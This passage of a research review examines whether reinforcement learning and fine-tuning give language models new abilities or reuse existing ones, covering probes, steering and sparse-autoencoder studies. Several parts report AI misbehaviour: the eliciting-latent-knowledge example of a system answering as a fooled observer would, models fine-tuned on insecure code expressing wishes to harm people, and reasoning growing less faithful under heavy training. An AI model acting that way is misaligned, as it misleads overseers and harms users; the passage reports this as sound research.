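The trained model did so by compressing steps. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a" without writing "bc" first. It also learnt to make independent contractions in a single step. Pretraining had shown neither kind of shortcut. Compressed steps started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500. The model reused many of them on later problems.

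The result depends on the token limit. The base model had already learned every rule, and with a higher limit it might have solved many of these problems using more steps. In that respect, the gain resembles the finishing that Yang measured. But besides writing less, the trained model used valid operations that were absent from pretraining. This is reasonable evidence that it learned a new procedure, though not that it became able to solve a new kind of problem.

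Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, this time asking it to simplify logic circuits. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it single simplification steps. At four levels of difficulty where the long solution didn't fit, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 tries, and every success used at least one valid compressed step. It also correctly applied a simplification that training had neither demonstrated nor required on 7 of 9 circuits.

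### Having the parts is not enough

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that even a model with all the component skills may not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning.

Qu used two simple operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave copies of a model different supervised training, tested each copy on 150 new problems with 64 samples per problem, and then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

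| Supervised training | Accuracy on F / G alone | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.180 → 0.482 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.893 → 1.000 |

The copy trained on F and G separately had both component skills but never sampled a correct combination, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. After training on a hundred worked combinations, it sometimes produced a correct full solution, and reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 sevenfold. Its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, also rose, so the copy was solving problems it had failed in all 64 earlier attempts, not only becoming more reliable on problems it could already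 sometimes solve.

Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception to the rule. After separate training on F and G, it also solved none of the test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 0.476. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning began, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. Reinforcement learning could amplify those rare successes, so a model that scores zero on a test may still earn reward in training.

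This largely reconciles the other results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics, where base models could already sometimes solve the problems in full and training made them succeed more often. In Zhang's and Abdulsalam's experiments, the models could earn rewards on easier problems and extend what they learnt to harder ones.

A reward for partial success can have the same effect. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles and found a family of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved in 128 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled. They then rewarded each program for every test it passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, but then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

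Component skills are harder to measure than full-solution support. Qu also trained copies on F and on 300 combinations, but never on G alone. These copies scored almost zero when asked for G by itself, but reinforcement learning still raised their pass@1 on combinations to between 0.17 and 0.40. They had evidently learnt to use G only as part of a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills improves predictions beyond those based on full-solution support.

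### Mid-training as preparation

When a model lacks a component skill, or has the components but never combines them, more reinforcement learning may not help. Mid-training on suitable worked examples can supply what is missing. Qu argues developers should judge mid-training by how well it prepares a model for reinforcement learning, not only by the model's scores immediately afterward.

Zhang and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems of that length, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the compute for reinforcement learning worked better, but including some mid-training still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

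Mid-training makes it harder to say where an ability came from. Reinforcement learning may only amplify abilities a model already has, but the model may have gained them in mid-training shortly before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training explains why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning much better than Llama models do. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested were Qwen models, so some of the ability they found in "base" models may come from mid-training rather than general pretraining.

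### The strongest systems

The controlled experiments used models with at most about 4 billion weights, on tasks with a few known operations and an exact check of every step. A real mathematics problem, by contrast, can have several good solutions that use different skills. The training runs were also short by industrial standards. Yue and colleagues stopped their own runs at 450 steps or fewer and left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

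Leading developers now do far more reinforcement learning than that. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives one of the more detailed public accounts, describing a model with a trillion weights. The model's reinforcement learning ran for thousands of steps and began without earlier training on written-out reasoning traces. The model eventually scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

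That is impressive, but it doesn't settle the question. The training curves that Microsoft AI presents first show pass@1, which would rise whether the model was gaining new solutions or getting more reliable at old ones. The model had also been mid-trained on 3.55 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Even without reasoning traces, that training could have supplied many of the component skills.

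OpenAI has published much less. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, the company said it used reinforcement learning to train its GPT-5.6 models, since replaced by newer ones, to reason before answering, but did not disclose their size, architecture, training data or methods. Outsiders would need to sample the model as it was before reinforcement learning to run Yue's test on such a system.

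Researchers can compare the base and finished versions of at least one very large model. DeepSeek has released the weights of both DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the finished model, so anyone with enough hardware can draw hundreds of answers from each. The comparison would still not isolate reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used distillation to combine them into one. If the finished model kept its lead when many answers were drawn per problem, researchers would still need the intermediate models to find out which stage was responsible.

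## Evidence from inside the network

Sampling can reveal an ability only if it sometimes shows in a model's answers. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find facts that the model represents but that never appear in its answers.

### Representing a fact without reporting it

Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and watches it through cameras. A thief takes the diamond and makes the cameras show a recording of it still in place. Suppose the system's internal model of the vault correctly represents the theft. If someone asks whether the diamond is safe, the system might answer from that model, or it might give the answer that a person watching the screen would give. The two answers are the same whenever the screen is accurate, so training on those cases can't show developers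 which way of answering the system has learnt. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Researchers have two main tools for studying this in language models, linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how its output changes. This can show that the direction is able to affect the output, but it may not do so when the model runs normally.

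Probes usually need labelled examples, which is a problem when people don't know the answers. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need labels. They turned each question into two statements, one for "yes" and one for "no", and searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two statements opposite truth values. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities assigned to the two statements, the search favours directions where p⁺ + p⁻ is close to 1 and the smaller of the two is close to 0. Without the second requirement, a direction that gave every statement 50% would also qualify. The method may find a property other than truth that also flips between the two statements, such as whether a particular person would agree with them.

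### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

In an early study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues examined what fine-tuning does to existing abilities, using small networks whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they took a network that counted how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

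Fine-tuning mostly produced small additions of this kind, which Jain and colleagues call wrappers. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the original ability, as did a little more training on the old kind of data. This is some evidence that fine-tuning doesn't overwrite what a network already does. However, the tasks were simple, and some were designed to offer a shortcut. Jain and colleagues also set a low bar by counting a capability as present if a linear layer could recover the right output from somewhere inside the network.

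### Better and worse readouts

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion weights. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The measure was sensitivity,

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a stronger "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance performance, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%, and a negative d′ means that the model tends to give human texts the stronger "AI" scores.

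The probes had a median sensitivity (d′) of 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The sensitivity of the models' own answers was mostly near zero or below, and post-training lowered it further, by 0.34 on average. A drop of that size would take a model from guessing, which ranks 50% of pairs correctly, to ranking about 40% correctly. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but it fell under all three of Laubrock's wordings of the question in only 8.

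The networks represented clues to who had written the texts, but apparently no general concept of authorship. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe, so the probes may have picked up ordinary differences in vocabulary. A probe trained on newspaper articles also ranked the chats backwards in the models where Laubrock tested it.

Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are a cleaner test. Probes separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the test could give. The models' answers were much less consistent:

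| Model | d′ of base model's answers | d′ after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training corrected the answers of four models, and the other two needed no correction. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

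Laubrock also tested affirmative statements about assorted facts. On these, the probes scored only about 2, most base models' answers scored not much lower, and post-training usually changed little. So post-training helped where answers were less accurate than what the model represented, and did much less where the model seemed to lack the facts. This is what one would expect if post-training mostly changes the readout.

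The difference between the two tasks may come from the training data. Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false questions in the supervised fine-tuning data of two of the models, but none about AI authorship. To test whether authorship questions would make a difference, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. Sensitivity on the newspaper articles reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. On the chats it fell to −0.58. The model's answers on individual chats also correlated with the scores of a news probe fitted to the base model before this training (rank correlation 0.68). Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answers to something the base model already represented, even where this made the answers wrong.

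Some of the changes began much earlier in the network than the word "readout" may suggest. Laubrock built hybrid networks with the lower layers (the earlier stages of computation) from one version of a model and the upper layers from another. In Apertus, replacing only the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with those from the fine-tuned version lowered its d′ on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.50. The repair of negated statements depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. These locations are approximate, because some hybrids did better or worse than both models they came from.

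Copying activations between versions of a model showed that, from the middle of the network onward, the difference that mattered was at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the text had sometimes changed too. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the negated statement from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. In Apertus, the share never rose above 23%. In OLMo 2, at least, fine-tuning changed the representation of the text as well as how the model used it.

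### The backtracking direction

The closest case to literal repurposing is backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B.

Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model answer 300 prompts, and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. They averaged the activations at layer 10 about 8 to 13 tokens before each of these points, then subtracted the average over the reasoning in general to get a direction associated with being about to backtrack. They calculated this direction once from the reasoning model's activations and once from the base model's activations on the same text. The two directions had a cosine similarity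 of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical and unrelated directions would usually be close to 0.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and worked about as well as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack when added to it. The base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract.

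Under the co-option interpretation, fine-tuning gave an existing direction a new effect, much as a new promoter let *E. coli* use an old transporter in the presence of oxygen. Ward and colleagues suspect that the base model uses the direction for some other concept, but they didn't identify one. This gap in the evidence doesn't refute co-option, because a co-opted trait may have had no earlier function.

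The repurposing interpretation would be doubtful if almost any disturbance made the reasoning model backtrack. Random noise did make it write "Wait" more often, but the chosen direction had a much larger effect. The interpretation would also be doubtful if the base model already responded to the direction by expressing doubt in other words, which the test would have missed because it counted only "wait" and "hmm". In that case, fine-tuning might have changed the model's phrasing more than the direction's function.

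The best test would be to see whether a base model without this direction still learns to backtrack, but Ward and colleagues did not run it. They examined only one reasoning model, and found the direction active through much of its reasoning, including where no backtracking followed. They call their result an "existence proof", which seems a fair description.

Even if fine-tuning reuses a direction, it may make larger changes elsewhere. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a model's reasoning as a series of switches between internal states. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, reasoning fine-tuning changed how these states followed one another over a whole solution. Transplanting the new switching patterns into base models improved their performance on hard problems. Fine-tuning may therefore keep many of the old representations while changing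 when the model uses them and for how long.

### Formatting and arithmetic

The reasoning model in the backtracking study had learnt from another model's solutions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from every stage of the model's training, so they could follow the same features throughout.

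Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Features for the content of a problem, such as its objects and units, became weaker. Du and colleagues then steered the starting model by adding the directions of the features that had grown:

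| Model | Strict accuracy | Accuracy ignoring format | Answers with the required tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering a few features did as well as reinforcement learning on strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and inside the required tags. But most of the gain came from better formatting. In one problem about DVDs, the starting model correctly reached 7 but was marked wrong because it left out the tags. Accuracy ignoring format rose only slightly, with margins of error so wide that there may have been no real improvement.

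The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned. The experiment therefore shows what a short run of reinforcement learning adds to a post-trained model, but provides little evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant.

Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, the model's accuracy, ignoring format, was 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model in that test, and 98% of its answers had the tags. Du and colleagues consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

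They also tested whether the starting model could already solve the problems that training seemed to fix. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples, so it could already produce full solutions to them. The problems weren't very hard for it, since about 24% of single samples were correct.

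Some features mattered for the arithmetic itself. When Du and colleagues removed a small set of them from the trained model, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the starting model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to sustain a computation that it could previously only begin, which would be more than a change of format, even if the model already had the features. Because the features were removed after training, the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning needed them.

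### From abilities to character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply a similar idea to an assistant's character. They propose that a network learns to model a wide range of characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare this to the evolution of vertebrate forelimbs, in which the same basic bones took on several uses.

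Much of their evidence comes from how training on one behaviour affects others. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes also express a wish to harm people. This is surprising if training only taught a coding habit, but makes sense if it made the Assistant more like someone who would sabotage another person's code. The account also explains why the effect goes away when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since someone who writes it on request need not be malicious.

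Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a feature controlling much of this broader misbehaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Another study found a direction that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

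Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Representations kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much post-training reuses. Some features appear only in post-trained models, though they made up less than 1% of features in one study. Many of them concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions.

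One of their own experiments is also hard to explain with a simple version of the account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. On heads, the user would ask for help with a harmless probability problem, and on tails, for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. The model was completing the user's words, so post-training had changed more than what the Assistant says. It may have spread the Assistant's preferences to other characters, or given the network preferences of its own.

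Heavy reinforcement learning gives a further reason to doubt that training only chooses between human-like characters. The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that under enough pressure, a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful, which such a choice wouldn't easily explain. Another post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, points out that pretraining data contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its persona would behave.

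Unreadable reasoning is not very strong evidence that a model's character has changed, since people also write notes that nobody else can follow. Marks and colleagues don't know whether models treat their reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour. They expect that much larger post-training runs could make the Assistant less like any persona from pretraining, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew considerably. Their account explains character better than skill. Adopting the persona of a careful mathematician may lead a model to check its work, but it can't give the model a method of proof it never learnt.
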